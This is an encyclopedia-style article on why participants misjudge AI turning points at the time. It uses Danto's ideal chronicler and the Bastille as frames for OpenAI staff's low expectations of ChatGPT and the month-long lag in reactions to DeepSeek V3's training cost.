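# Delayed and mistaken recognition of AI turning points by the people taking part

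## What it means to recognise a turning point while it is happening

Recognition of a turning point is delayed when the people taking part do not see how important it is while it is happening. This has happened several times in artificial intelligence (AI) since 2022. In the same period, people have also made the opposite mistake of declaring moments decisive when little came of them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "low-key research preview", and some of its staff bet on how many users it would have in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes. OpenAI's president reported that it had a million users within five days. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its model V3 and reported a strikingly low training cost. The figure drew little reaction until weeks later, after DeepSeek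 had released R1, a model built on V3.

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, answer questions and converse. A pretrained model is a language model after this broad first training, before its developers train it further for a purpose such as conversation. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained further to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. DeepSeek made R1, a reasoning model, from the pretrained version of V3.

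### Turning points, misses and false alarms

A turning point is an event that people judge, in hindsight, to have been followed by a lasting change in the course of developments. *Turning points* (2008), a post on the blog Understanding Society, describes a system that persists in one pattern until a contingent event occurs, and then persists in another pattern from which it is hard to return. The post suggests the New Deal as an example from American history, since its laws and policies narrowed the choices of later governments. The idea applies only to things with some inertia, because a system must have a settled course before it can depart from one.

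Participants are the people whose work or decisions were part of the event, or who had to respond to it. For AI these are mostly developers, their rivals, investors and officials. The recognition lag is the time between the event and the first dated sign that a named group of participants treated it as important. The group has to be named because groups react at different speeds. Engineers may study a technical report on the day it appears while investors ignore it for a month, and a lag for "the world" would average over people who had little in common. The sign has to be dated because people revise their memories of what they expected once they know the outcome.

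Participants miss a turning point when they judge an event minor and it later proves important. They raise a false alarm when they judge an event decisive and it later proves minor. Understanding Society gives a political example of a false alarm. When Nguyen van Thieu took office in South Vietnam in 1967, supporters announced a new era, but the old policies continued. Participants can also correctly judge an event to be important or minor, so there are four possible outcomes.

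| Outcome | Participants' judgement at the time | Later judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised in time | Important, early enough to act on | Important |
| Recognised late | Minor at first, then important while the event was still unfolding | Important |
| Missed | Minor throughout | Important |
| False alarm | Decisive | Minor |

Whether recognition counts as late or missed depends on when one takes the event to have ended. The table also omits events that everyone correctly judged minor, which are by far the largest class. The historian William Sewell, in *Logics of History* (2005), calls a surprising break with routine a rupture, and observes that ruptures happen daily and that people usually repair, suppress or ignore them. A bar fight usually ends when the bouncer throws someone out, but very occasionally it draws in the police, sets off a riot and alters a city's politics for years.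 An observer who treated every bar fight as the start of a riot would never miss one, but would almost always be wrong. Anyone who claims that participants should have noticed an event therefore has to consider how many similar events they were right to ignore.

### Capability, uptake and consequences

Participants can misjudge what a system can do, how widely and quickly people will adopt it, and what the consequences will be. These judgements rest on different evidence. Before release, developers can test a system's capabilities directly, though imperfectly. Adoption depends on the choices of people who have never seen the system. The consequences depend on how rivals, investors and governments respond to the system, to one another and, in some cases, to its adoption.

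Someone can therefore be right about what a model can do and wrong about how people will respond to it. The developers of ChatGPT knew their model's abilities better than anyone outside the company, but the betting pool was about how many people would try it. A colleague who guessed a million would have won, but would still have had no particular reason to expect competitors to change their plans. V3's published report let specialists judge the model and its cost. To anticipate the effect on share prices, they would also have had to judge what investors believed about the cost of AI and what might shake that belief.

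Whether participants "saw it coming" therefore often has no single answer. A laboratory's engineers may have understood a model well but the public poorly, while the reverse may have been true of an investor.

### Danto's ideal chronicler

In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), the philosopher Arthur Danto gave the best-known argument that contemporaries cannot know the significance of what they witness. The argument starts from narrative sentences, which describe an event by referring to a later one. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is about rebels in Prague throwing crown officials out of a window that year, but it describes the event as the start of a war that lasted until 1648.

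Danto then imagines an ideal chronicler, who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it all down at once. In 1618 the chronicler could record who was thrown from the window, who threw them and why, and the alarm at court. The chronicler could not write that the Thirty Years War had begun, because the war had not yet lasted thirty years. *What did Danto show?*, a philosophical paper that reconstructs the argument, repeats another of Danto's examples, in which the chronicler at Isaac Newton's birth could record only that a child was born, since Newton did not become eminent until decades later.

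Historians write narrative sentences all the time. Danto concludes that even a perfect record of the present would be incomplete as history, and that no further observation at the time could complete it. Each later event also allows new narrative sentences about 1618, so nobody ever has the complete description of what happened in Prague. *Danto's Dialectic*, another study of the book, describes its broader aim as proving that substantive philosophy of history, which claims knowledge of the course of history as a whole, violates the conditions under which historical knowledge is possible.

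"Turning point" is the same kind of expression, since calling the release of ChatGPT a turning point describes 30 November 2022 by what came afterwards. On the day, a real change of direction and a passing disturbance can look the same. The sociologist Andrew Abbott argues in *On the Concept of Turning Point* (1997) that only time spent on the new course separates them. He therefore adds a condition to Danto's point, which is that the new course has to last and one later event is not enough. By that standard, verdicts on recent AI are provisional, because ChatGPT has been public for less than four years and DeepSeek's V3 for less than two.

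Understanding Society concludes that people cannot know whether they are at a turning point. That follows if "know" means certainty, but they may still be able to estimate how likely it is. Danto's argument concerns the descriptions that a witness can assert. An adviser at court in 1618 could not have asserted that a thirty-year war had begun, but could have judged that a long war had become much more likely than it was a week earlier, and later events would have shown how good that judgement was. The story of the chronicler does not exclude this, since a chronicler with complete knowledge of the armies, treasuries and intentions of 1618 would presumably have given better odds than anyone else alive.

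*What did Danto show?* deliberately leaves prediction aside, on the grounds that historians mostly seek explanations. It argues that Danto's cases have negligible practical importance, because everyone already knows that an explanation can't be confirmed until the matter is settled. That is fair to historians, who can wait, but participants have to decide before then. For them, the more useful part of the paper is its account of why an event's significance can be impossible to recognise at the time.

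Sometimes the facts that would show whether an event is a turning point do not exist yet. When a population of animals splits, its descendants may or may not become a new species, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett remarked that one can tell only much later that the split was where the new species began. In other cases the facts exist, but people lack the concept they need to notice them. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in Cwm Idwal, a valley in Wales, and walked past scored rocks, perched boulders and moraines without realising that a glacier had left them. Darwin later wrote that the valley showed what had happened there at least as plainly as a burnt-down house would.

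The two AI cases roughly follow this division. ChatGPT's first week resembles the splitting population, because in November 2022 a million people had not yet decided to try it, and studying the model more closely could not have shown what they would do. The cost of V3 is closer to the Welsh valley. DeepSeek had published the figure, and readers who passed over it in December 2024 could have noticed it, since the main obstacle was inattention rather than a missing concept. Even for a reader who noticed the figure, its effect on markets was still an open question.

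People called some events historic at once and still do. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), which tested Danto's claim on American diplomatic cables, gives the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall as examples. These show that an immediate judgement can be right, but not how often, because whoever picks the examples already knows which judgements held up. Both events also had a worldwide audience from the start.

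### The Bastille in nine days

On 11 July 1789 Louis XVI dismissed Necker, his reforming minister, and began to surround Paris and Versailles with troops. He seemed ready to dissolve the National Assembly, which the commoners' representatives had proclaimed the previous month. Parisians looked for weapons. On the morning of the 14th a crowd took thirty to forty thousand muskets from the Invalides, almost without resistance, then crossed the city to the Bastille to get the gunpowder stored there. Nearly a hundred attackers died in the assault. The crowd found seven prisoners inside, four forgers and three madmen.

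Sewell follows the Assembly's reaction day by day through its minutes. The news reached Versailles that evening, and the minutes record it as "disastrous news". On the 15th the deputies had the facts right but still feared that the violence would strengthen the king, when in fact it weakened him. By the 16th the king had ordered the troops away, and the deputy Mounier, just back from a jubilant Paris, told the Assembly that the city had earned its liberty by its courage. On the 17th the king came to Paris and put on the insurgents' rosette.

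The doctrine of legitimate revolution took a little longer to form. On 20 July a conservative deputy, Lally-Tolendal, proposed a motion against political violence. To protect the men of the 14th, his opponents distinguished riots from "legitimate and necessary revolutions". Three days later a crowd murdered two officials, and deputies who wanted to condemn the killings contrasted them with the storming of the Bastille. Even the conservative Malouet now called the events of the 14th "a national insurrection against despotism". Before that summer "revolution" had meant any great change in the affairs of a state, but within nine days of the Bastille's fall it had also come to mean a rising in which the people rightfully replace a regime by force.

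How long recognition took depends on whose reaction one measures. The Assembly took two days if Mounier's speech counts as the first sign, and six if only an explicit doctrine counts. Parisians reacted faster. The crowd displayed the captured flag as its own on the 14th, and a newspaper dated the 17th described the assault as a rising of liberty against despotism. All of this evidence is contemporary, which makes the case stronger than one that rests on memoirs.

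Several circumstances helped people recognise the turning point. France had been in open crisis for months, so nobody needed persuading to pay attention, and the main consequence, the king's retreat, came within the week. The deputies also had a motive, because their own power now rested on what the crowd had done and they could hardly go on calling it a massacre. Their recognition was also part of the event. Sewell argues that the taking of the Bastille became a founding revolution only once the Assembly and the king had endorsed that interpretation. His definition of a historical event even requires that contemporaries notice it. A study of missed turning points cannot adopt that requirement, because it would exclude the cases being studied.

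The deputies quickly recognised that power had changed hands and that the rising had caused it. They could not have foreseen the Terror, or the later revolutions modelled on theirs, and here Danto's argument fully holds. They may also have given too much weight to the fall of the Bastille, because of the prison's sinister reputation and the deaths there. Jacques Godechot, the historian on whom Sewell chiefly relies, thought the bloodless capture of the Invalides was the decisive military action, because it showed that the king could not count on his troops. DeepSeek's models offer a comparable case, since the company published its cost figure with V3 but the public reaction followed R1.

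The events of the following weeks are harder to sort into the four outcomes. From about 20 July, villages across France armed themselves against brigands they believed were cutting the unripe grain. The brigands did not exist, and according to the research that Sewell finds most convincing, most villagers asked their local lords or magistrates to lead them. The deputies at Versailles thought the reports showed the beginning of a general peasant rising against feudal dues and perhaps against property itself. On the night of 4 August they abolished the feudal system and the privileges of nobles, clergy, towns and provinces, partly because a group of reformers had planned it and partly in a rush of enthusiasm. Although the deputies had misunderstood the panic, their response to it changed French village life far more than the panic had.

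## Interviews and recollections: what OpenAI's staff expected of ChatGPT

Sewell could follow the French Assembly's change of mind from day to day because he had its minutes. OpenAI has published no comparable record for November 2022. Most of the evidence about what its staff expected of ChatGPT consists of recollections from people who already knew the outcome. Dated records from before then, such as posts and messages, are scarce. Recollections are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overstate how well one foresaw an outcome.

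ChatGPT combined a language model with a web page where anyone could chat with it. The model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, the successors to OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Before ChatGPT, the company had mainly sold developers access to its models through an API, which let their programs send text to a model and get an answer back. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), for which four members of the team gave interviews, traces the chatbot to a December 2021 project that could search the web and write answers. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI also had a much stronger model, GPT-4, which it did not release until March 2023.

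### A weaker model than the one they had

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the team that developed ChatGPT, told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley in an interview after the launch that GPT-4 had already finished training, so no one at the company was that excited about a chatbot built on a weaker model. He said thirty or forty friends and relatives of the staff had tried it and basically liked it, but none raved about it.

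Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave the same reason at greater length in 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He thought GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022. Once the staff were used to it, GPT-3.5 no longer seemed very good, and many feared that nobody would care about a product that used it. OpenAI had originally planned to launch a chatbot with GPT-4, but Altman and a few others came to think that the public would find it overwhelming to get the new model and the chat interface at once, almost as if a machine had passed the Turing test. They wanted to release the interface first, with GPT-3.5, but most of their colleagues did not.

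On the first anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4 (Teo, *ChatGPT just turned one*). In earlier interviews, he had described a less orderly process. In Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023), which Fortune published eight weeks after the launch, Brockman recalled that test users did not know what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the data to train them. It returned to the general one almost as a last resort, and Brockman admitted he had doubted that the general one would work.

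He was blunter with Forbes in February 2023, saying "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Forbes reported that the company had decided in autumn 2022 to shelve the chatbot, but changed its mind in November, after the specialised versions had failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off a wave of interest in AI.

Altman's account of a staged release and Brockman's account of a last resort could both be true of different months. Where they conflict, Brockman's deserves more weight because he gave it within three months of the launch. Altman gave his more than two years after the launch, when a deliberate plan would have been more flattering to remember.

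OpenAI's leadership took the decision to release ChatGPT seriously. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC in December 2023 that the executives had spent an entire meeting on it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*. Some were unsure that the tool was worth the company's time. OpenAI had a limited supply of the chips that run its models, and it saw itself as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. Lightcap takes the length of the discussion as a sign that the subject was important, but a company would also have this kind of discussion about a side project that would use up scarce equipment.

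The team also had ordinary reasons to be pessimistic, given how earlier chatbots had fared. Its members told The Verge that they saw chatbots as an unremarkable area of machine learning with no successful precedent. OpenAI had demonstrated one at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no attention. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a bot that generated false research. Christina Kim, a researcher on the team, recalled that they expected the public to respond with either indifference or contempt.

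### The staff bets

Employees' guesses about how many users ChatGPT would have are the closest thing to a pre-launch forecast. Nobody has published the guesses themselves, so they too are known only from later accounts, which disagree.

The Atlantic reported the first-week pool, with its highest guess of 100,000, in the November 2023 passage that Willison quotes. Its account relies on one unnamed employee. Karen Hao, who co-wrote the article, gives a different account in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). In the book, the bets were on the first weekend and ranged from a few thousand to tens of thousands, while 100,000 was the number of users the company prepared its servers for. The Verge describes a poll on the company's Slack in which most people guessed between 10,000 and 50,000. Someone suggested a million, and others replied that this was wildly optimistic.

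There may have been several rounds of guessing, or people may have remembered one round differently. The figure of 100,000 could well have been both the top bet and the server capacity, but people may also have confused one with the other in memory. Hao contributed to two of the three versions, so they are not fully independent. All three are consistent with typical guesses in the tens of thousands or lower.

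OpenAI released ChatGPT on a Wednesday, and on the following Monday, 5 December, Altman posted that it had passed a million users. The highest guess in The Atlantic's version was 100,000 for the whole week, which was too low by at least a factor of ten with two days still to go. Most of the guesses in The Verge's poll were too low by a factor of 20 to 100, and any guess of a few thousand was too low by a factor of several hundred. The million is OpenAI's own round number, and Neuron Makers, an anonymous online history, points out that the company never published an audited count. But even half a million users would have been five times the 100,000 guess.

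If The Verge is right about the suggestion of a million, one person at OpenAI guessed almost exactly the right number, and it is untrue that nobody there imagined such a result. The tenfold error would then apply only to the highest guess that colleagues took seriously. The staff as a group were still wrong, because those who replied dismissed the suggestion, and the company prepared for a small launch.

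Kahn reports that Altman told an audience of investors and journalists in San Francisco on 12 January 2023 that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", including the hype. For the first five days, that would mean 100,000 users, the same as the highest bet in The Atlantic's version. This was a loose remark made six weeks after the launch, not a forecast, but it suggests that he remembered expecting a success of some size, whereas Brockman remembered expecting very little.

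### Right about the model, wrong about the public

The staff's low opinion of the technology has held up fairly well. Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an oral history that MIT Technology Review published in March 2023, reports that people at OpenAI saw the release as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology and wanted the public's feedback to help correct some of its flaws. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the team, said they had not wanted to oversell it as "a big fundamental advance". He later told The Verge that the model could not even do arithmetic. Futurism, writing about the same oral history, added that GPT-3.5 and its predecessors had been publicly available for some time. A developer who had used them would have found little astonishing in ChatGPT's abilities.

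The staff misjudged how popular ChatGPT would be. Schulman gave Manke three explanations for its popularity. It was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality. It made things up slightly less often, which may have made it just reliable enough for people to tolerate. People also showed one another how to use it and got ideas from what others were doing.

A private trial could hardly have revealed the last of these, because a few dozen friends, each trying the chatbot alone, do not keep seeing one another's examples. Schulman recalled, in Heaven's oral history, that screenshots of ChatGPT filled his Twitter feed for some days after the release. The trial also left out the experience of finding a free tool by chance and trying it without prompting from its makers. Nick Turley, who led work on the product, emailed every tester every day to ask how it was going.

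Schulman's second explanation makes it hard to separate capability from uptake. If a small drop in the rate of errors was enough to make the system tolerable to millions of people, then the staff were right that the technical change was small but missed why it mattered. Schulman offered this only as a possibility, and no one has tested it. More than three months after the launch, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended, told the oral history's interviewer that he and his colleagues did not understand why ChatGPT was so popular.

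Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, had a simpler explanation for the staff's mistake. She said they worked on the models so much that they forgot how surprising the models could be to outsiders. Altman's story about GPT-4 fits this explanation, because the staff compared ChatGPT with a better system they used at work, while almost everyone else compared it with search engines and customer-service bots or had nothing to compare it with.

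The Verge puts the number of testers in the small trial at about 50, and Fedus recalled that about a tenth of them used the chatbot every day. Before the launch, the team took this as weak interest; afterward, they saw it as an early sign that people would keep using it. A tenth of 50 is five people, and two of them may have been the company founders whom Kim remembered talking to the chatbot for 12 to 16 hours a day. Either a niche product or a mass-market one could have a handful of enthusiasts in a trial, so the pessimists did not overlook a clear sign that ChatGPT would become popular.

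The staff were also wrong about how ChatGPT would affect their own company. Altman told Stratechery that no one had thought OpenAI would become a giant consumer business, and Lightcap's description of the company as a supplier to developers and firms suggests the same.

It is less clear whether they were wrong about GPT-4. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman wrote that the world took notice of ChatGPT, "and then much more when we launched GPT‑4". If so, the team was right that GPT-4 would cause more excitement and had only underrated ChatGPT. Eleven months earlier, in *Reflections*, he had written that OpenAI had always known in the abstract that a tipping point would come, and that "to our surprise" it turned out to be ChatGPT. The order of events supports *Reflections*. Microsoft had announced its multibillion-dollar investment and OpenAI had started charging for subscriptions before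 GPT-4 was available under its own name. But GPT-4 followed so soon that nobody can say how long the interest in ChatGPT would have lasted without it.

### Signs that some of them expected more

The best evidence on the other side is Altman's announcement of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which Willison reproduces in his 2025 post. Altman wrote that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal, i think", and described a future in which people talk to a computer and get what they want. He was right, and the record dates from the release itself, but his prediction was about a whole class of products and included no dates or figures. In the same thread he called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations and "very much a research release", and he didn't predict that it would be a big deal itself.

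His later accounts are more confident. He told Stratechery that many people had thought ChatGPT would flop, and that he had thought it would do well, though not as well as it did. He wanted a chat product partly because young people communicate mostly by text. In *Reflections* he recalls that developers enjoyed chatting with the model on a test page OpenAI provided, and that the company thought a demo built around this would show people something important about the future. Lightcap independently remembers him as the advocate of "just trying it", because he thought there was something personal about exchanging text with a model.

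Schulman told Heaven that he had expected the chatbot to gain a following, though nothing like its actual popularity. This qualifies Brockman's statement to Forbes that none of them had found it useful, and Schulman's own statement to Manke that no one was that excited. The Verge cites a New York Times report that some team members worried that competitors would release chatbots first. Those team members must have seen some value in being first, even if they had no idea how many users it would bring.

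Altman and the team disagree about who made the decision to release ChatGPT. Altman recalled finally saying "Let's do it" over the objections of most of the staff. Fedus and Kim told The Verge that Schulman cast the deciding vote and that Altman pushed for release alongside him. They also remember the timing differently. Altman recalled coming back from a break around Thanksgiving to hear that the launch was a day away, while the team recalled cancelling Thanksgiving to finish a two-week sprint. These details matter little in themselves, but they show how much memories of a famous decision differed within about two years, which is a reason to be cautious about anyone's memory of having supported a project that later succeeded.

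Altman and Schulman may have pushed for the release as hard as people say without expecting a mass audience. Releasing a finished prototype for free cost little compared with training a new model, so even a small chance of learning something useful could justify it. People talk about "just trying it" when they are unsure of the result.

### How reliable the testimony is

Hindsight bias should make people claim more foresight than they had. Most of the OpenAI staff cited here claim less than that bias would predict, and several, especially Brockman, admit they doubted a product that made their company famous. In this respect, their accounts are more credible than the usual memoir of a success.

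A story of surprise could also benefit OpenAI, however. It makes the product look irresistible, because the public took it up before its makers had thought to sell it. OpenAI was raising money when Altman and Brockman first told the story in January 2023. Kahn notes that a cynic might connect the timing of the release itself with the funding round, and that OpenAI called it a coincidence. Surprise also helps defend the company against a charge of recklessness, because if it had foreseen tens of millions of users, it would have to explain why it tested so little beforehand. The story also became a tradition among employees, who put the phrase "low-key research preview" on laptop stickers. After repeating an anecdote for years, people may remember the anecdote better than the event.

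There are also fewer witnesses than the number of articles suggests. Fedus appears in the oral history, the anniversary posts and The Verge's interviews. Futurism and Willison quote Heaven's interviews and add no new ones. Apart from the unnamed sources, most of what the public knows comes from fewer than ten people, nearly all of whom worked on the product or ran the company.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused Altman of abandoning the company's nonprofit mission, produced sworn testimony from people with other interests. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, many made public in January 2026. OpenAI board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley testified that they had learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley found it extremely concerning that a "major release" could happen without the board's knowledge. Altman replied that ChatGPT was a research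 preview using existing technology. He said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, and acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the board about this release.

The jury heard much of this again in May 2026. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) covers Toner's testimony. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of notice.

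The fact that Altman did not tell the board about the launch is weak evidence that he thought it was minor. Toner said that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed, so silence from Altman was normal. The witnesses also had reasons to describe the launch as they did. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and calling the launch a "major release" makes his silence look worse. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* notes. Describing the launch as a minor preview suited Altman's interests, but his wording matches his posts of 30 November 2022, which he wrote before he had anything to defend.

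KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but the verdict did not depend on what anyone had expected of ChatGPT. GeekWire's long account of the exhibits mentions no pre-launch estimate of user numbers. It notes that the exhibits are a partial record, which Musk's side selected to support his case, so a forecast may still exist in OpenAI's files.

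OpenAI's actions before the launch are better evidence of what it expected than its staff's later statements, because a company expecting many users would have had good reason to act differently. The team released ChatGPT shortly before the winter holidays, and Turley said he would certainly not have done so had he known it would be a big deal. The servers failed within hours, when users in Japan arrived while the researchers were asleep. OpenAI also had no paid version ready, although it badly wanted revenue. Mira Murati, then a senior executive, wrote in her notes at the time that the company's most-cited goal in 2022 was $100 million in revenue, and Altman had told her that reaching it was important to keep Microsoft investing. Kahn saw documents that projected just under $30 million for that year. With revenue so far below its goal, OpenAI would probably have prepared a subscription if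 it had expected millions of customers within the week.

### The first weeks after the launch

Once the users arrived, people at OpenAI changed their minds within days. Fedus told The Verge that he and his colleagues realised the next day that the launch was big. Altman remembers a slower process. Traffic fell each night and people around him said "It's over", but the next day it rose to a new peak. By the fifth day he recognised a growth pattern he had seen in start-ups such as Airbnb and Dropbox, and he called the company together to warn that the coming months would be crazy. By his account, few employees grasped how crazy they would be. His post about the first million users, also on the fifth day, is the earliest dated sign that he thought the response worth announcing.

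The records are much better from January 2023 onward. In mid-January Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging, and said that sooner was best. About two weeks later Altman texted him that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, as many as it could serve, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Figures from outside the company for ChatGPT's first two months range from more than 30 million users (The Verge) to 100 million (GeekWire).

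By then OpenAI had also written down its new expectations. In documents that Kahn saw, it forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024, with ChatGPT as the way to attract customers. Even that forecast was probably too low, since The Verge described ChatGPT in December 2024 as a $4 billion revenue engine. According to Lopatto's report from the trial, Altman testified that 2023 was "the beginning of the inflection" and that OpenAI realised then that it would need a lot more computing power.

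The dated evidence about rivals begins after the launch. Kahn's article of 25 January 2023 mentions reports that Google had declared an internal "code red" over the threat to its search business. By that account, Google recognized the threat within eight weeks of the launch, but this doesn't show what its managers had thought of chatbots in November.

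## Dated documents: DeepSeek V3, R1 and the month between them

Most of the evidence about ChatGPT's launch comes from memory. The reactions to DeepSeek are easier to reconstruct because many people published them the same day. Specialists noticed V3's low training cost within a day. Share prices fell a month later, after R1, and many people who reacted at that point misunderstood what the cost figure covered.

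### From the first preview to the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund called High-Flyer. By November 2024 it had put a trial version of its reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, on the web. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reported that users could send the model 50 messages a day for free and read its reasoning steps. On several mathematics and problem-solving tests, the model did about as well as o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

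On 25 December DeepSeek posted V3's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, without any documentation. The next day DeepSeek (2024) announced V3 as its "biggest leap forward yet" and published a technical report. DeepSeek's list of releases dates its phone app to 15 January 2025 and R1 to 20 January. Anyone could download R1's weights too. DeepSeek charged developers $0.55 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to R1 and $2.19 per million that R1 produced. The prices for o1-preview were $15 and $60, about 27 times as much, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study by an economist at Italy's central bank.

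By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store. That day Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, lost about $590 billion in market value (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026, *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*).

### How long each group took

The recognition lag ranged from hours to a month, depending on the group.

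| Group | First public sign after V3 (26 December) | First public sign after R1 (20 January) |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | Same day | Same day |
| General and technology press | 26 December (technology), 30 December (general) | 21 January |
| Investors, judged by share prices | None clear before R1 | 24–27 January |
| Officials | None clear before R1 | 27 January |

Among specialists, OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy posted on 26 December that DeepSeek had trained a leading model "on a joke of a budget" (reproduced by Maginative). The same day, Willison (2024), in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, called the training cost "by far the most interesting detail" of the report. AI News' *DeepSeek v3* (2024), a digest of several hundred Twitter accounts and discussion channels, put the $5.5 million training cost in its headline. In *DeepSeek v3*, a long review from around the turn of the year, the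 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was already asking how governments could regulate such models if they cost so little to train.

These early reactions show that the information had reached people who understood it, but they are weaker evidence that those people saw a turning point. Writers of AI newsletters call something remarkable most weeks. Cheung (2024), in *China's open-source AI champion*, wrote on 30 December that the walls between open and closed AI were "crumbling faster than ever", which suggests that the process was already under way. Karpathy and Willison were more specific and picked out the figure that later alarmed investors, though neither predicted the alarm in those posts.

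The technology press reported V3 on the day of its announcement, while the general press took a few days. *China's new AI model claims to beat competitors* (Cheng, 2024) reported the $5.5 million figure in China Daily on 30 December. The American business channel CNBC covered V3 at about the same time, weeks before the market moved. The evidence is Mowshowitz's review, in which he complained that the channel had been "a bit hoodwinked" by DeepSeek's test scores.

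Taboga dates the investors' reaction to 24–27 January, four to seven days after R1 and 29 to 32 days after V3. By then the first figures on the app's popularity and the first outside analyses of R1 had circulated. Between Friday's close and Monday's, Nvidia fell 17.0% and an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%, while the S&P 500 fell 1.5% and Meta rose 1.9%. The losses were concentrated among companies that supply computing power, which fits the view that investors were reacting to the cost of AI. Taboga warns that companies were also reporting earnings around that time, and does not claim that DeepSeek caused the whole decline. Share prices are also a crude measure of when investors recognized the change, since some may have worried for weeks before enough of them sold.

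Officials left the fewest public statements. President Donald Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry on 27 January, while speaking to House Republicans in Florida. Two days earlier, Small Wars Journal (2025), a military and security publication, had discussed a CNBC film about DeepSeek and warned that China had exaggerated its advances before. Governments may have studied V3 privately in December, so their real lag could be much shorter than the public record suggests.

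Huynh and colleagues measured the gap in attention between specialists and everyone else by counting posts that mentioned DeepSeek in 17 communities on the social network Bluesky. The communities included AI researchers, artists and eleven academic disciplines. Shortly after 20 January, mentions rose slightly in the four groups closest to the technology, which were AI research, general AI discussion, computer science and engineering. The other groups stayed largely flat until 27 January. Mentions in most groups, whatever their subject, then peaked within two days of that date. In the weeks around R1, about 11% of the AI researchers and 5% of the economists posted about DeepSeek, compared with 0.4% of the marine biologists. The data begin on 1 January, so they cannot be used to tell how the same groups received V3.

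At least one prominent American, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had changed his mind about Chinese AI before V3 existed. In May 2024 he said the United States was two to three years ahead of China in AI. According to RADII's *Underdog Chinese AI DeepSeek Shakes Up the Tech World*, he admitted by November, after R1-Lite-Preview and a strong model from Alibaba, that Chinese progress had shocked him.

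### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.576 million

The cost figure is the number of hours DeepSeek ran its chips, multiplied by an assumed price per hour. The chips were H800s, a reduced-performance version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the hours for each stage of training.

| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
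| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Further training for conversation and other tasks | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives the total in the first row. DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 of these chips, so the overall total equals about 57 days of continuous work. One reason for the low cost is a design called mixture of experts, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, but uses only 37 billion for each token.

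The report states that the total covers only "the official training of DeepSeek-V3". It excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of a design to learn what that part contributes. Because the total is hours multiplied by a rental price, it also excludes salaries. DeepSeek did not actually pay the $2 rent, since it trained V3 on its own cluster. In the last stage, the company also trained V3 on the output of an internal model from the R1 series, and the total presumably excludes the cost of creating that model.

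The report's introduction discloses the exclusions directly after the total. Mowshowitz wrote within days that the estimate was fair "if you exclude non-compute costs, which is standard".

### What readers took the figure to mean

Many readers took the $5.576 million for the whole cost of creating the model. In December Cheng was already comparing it with the "development cost" of models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. In a segment transcribed by GoTranscript as *China's AI Leap*, CNBC compared the $5.6 million that DeepSeek spent "to build" V3 with the $5 billion a year that OpenAI was spending. OpenAI's figure covered the whole company, including staff, research and serving hundreds of millions of users, while DeepSeek's covered only one successful training run. In its description of the channel's January film, CNBC Africa repeated that V3 took "less than $6 million to build".

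A second error was to attribute the figure to R1. Fortune (2025) correctly reported on 28 January that the $6 million was for V3, R1's precursor. More than a year later, *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still gave "under $6 million" as R1's training cost. The same paper calls the effect on the market "immediate", although it dates R1 to 20 January and Nvidia's fall to the 27th. It leaves out the month in which the figure was public and share prices did not react.

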